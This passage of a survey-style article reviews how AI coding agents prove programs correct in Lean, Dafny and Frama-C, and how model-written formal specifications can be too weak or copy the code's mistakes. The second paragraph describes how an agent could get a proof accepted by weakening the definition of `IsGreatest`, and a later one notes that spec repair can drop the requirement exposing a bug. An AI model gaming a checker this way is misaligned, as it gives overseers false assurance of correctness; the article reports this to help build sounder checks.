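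Later systems do much better at proofs for existing code. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that its system, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, verified 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench (92.7%). Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, tested ordinary coding agents on 100 proof tasks from Lean software projects. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex solved 93 to 100 of them, depending on the model and its settings.

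The totals fell to between 82 and 89 when Lwin counted only proofs that relied on Lean's standard axioms, partly because some projects already contained unproved statements. Lwin also explains how an agent could get a proof accepted without proving the intended theorem. In Lean, `IsGreatest` means that a number belongs to a set and that no member is larger. An agent could redefine it to require only membership, so that the theorem would look the same but be much easier to prove. A checker therefore has to check the proof and also compare the final theorem's meaning with that of the original.

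Whole software projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 Lean projects with fixed specifications and required them to write both the code and the proofs. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting met every specification in 27 projects. It met 87.3% of the individual specifications, and the ones it missed tended to depend on properties of the whole project. Each run had a 90-minute limit, and stronger models have appeared since.

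### Formal specifications that misstate the request

All these success rates count programs proven to meet their formal specification, which may still differ from what the user asked for. Bursuc and colleagues examined five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task, so in roughly a quarter of these cases the proof was valid but did not establish what the task's author had intended.

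Ye and colleagues found some faulty specifications by letting agents prove that no program could satisfy them. This method exposes contradictions, but it can't detect a specification that is too weak to rule out many wrong programs. People reviewed all the specifications in that benchmark by hand.

If a model writes the specification after seeing the code, it may copy the code's mistakes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 500 correct and 903 wrong C programs that people had written for programming contests. They gave three models the request and the program, without saying whether the program was correct, and had each model write a formal specification. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification. For a wrong program, a good specification should make the proof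 fail.

One of the correct programs shows how a specification can copy the code. The request was to count the cells in a diamond shape that starts as one cell and grows by one layer at a time. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the program, it wrote a specification that required the result to equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, and Frama-C proved this at once. When it also saw the request, it wrote a specification that described the growth layer by layer, and Frama-C could not complete the proof. The copied formula was easy to prove because it repeated the code, and a wrong formula copied the same way would have been just as easy to prove.

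The table shows how often Frama-C verified programs when the models were given both the request and the code. The second and third columns of percentages are calculated from the published counts, and the last is based on the assumption that half of all programs are wrong.

| Model | Correct programs verified (%) | Wrong programs verified (%) | Wrong share of verified programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
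| GPT-5.5 | 25.2 | 3.7 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.6 | 7.6 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6 | 9.2 | 39 |

A successful proof was therefore evidence that the program was correct, especially with the strongest model, but far from a guarantee. For all three models, when a specification let a wrong program through, it had more often repeated the program's mistake than been too weak to catch it. A failed proof was little evidence that the program was wrong, since most correct programs failed too. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a proof can fail because of the specification, the program or the limits of the prover.

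Wang, Chen and colleagues could confirm that a specification was faithful to the request for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. The true share may be higher, because they could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, many of them complex. Another 176 had syntax errors. They had also switched off the models' thinking mode. Still, HoarePrompt, an older method in which a model reasons about a program's states in ordinary language, was better at predicting whether programs met their requests. The formal method probably did worse because it counted every failed proof as a sign of a wrong program.

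When GPT-5.5 could revise its specifications after seeing messages from the verifier, Frama-C, the number of correct programs it verified rose from 110 to 166, but the number of wrong programs with a faithful specification fell slightly, from 256 to 251. Repairing the specification after a failed proof makes sense if the program is correct, but if the program is wrong, the repair may remove the requirement that exposed the bug.

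Even specifications written from the request alone can be too weak. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that guarantees written by GPT-4-generation models from descriptions in words caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a newer model, Qwen3.6-Flash. The task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and to return −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications, eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 for every list. Only five were correct, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong version.

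The mistake matters for a program whose loop stops one position too early. On the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the correct answer is position 1, but this program never checks that position and returns −1, which the weak specification allows.

Dai and colleagues tried to make a model less likely to repeat a mistake when it writes the same specification twice. They break up the model's draft specifications and build two small formal languages from the pieces, so that the same statement has a different structure in each. The model then writes the specification separately in both languages, and the system accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Among accepted specifications that allowed all the right outputs, those from this method rejected 96.2% of faulty programs on LiveCodeBench, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative.

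The solver compares the two versions only with each other, so it won't detect a mistake that appears in both languages because the model misread the request.
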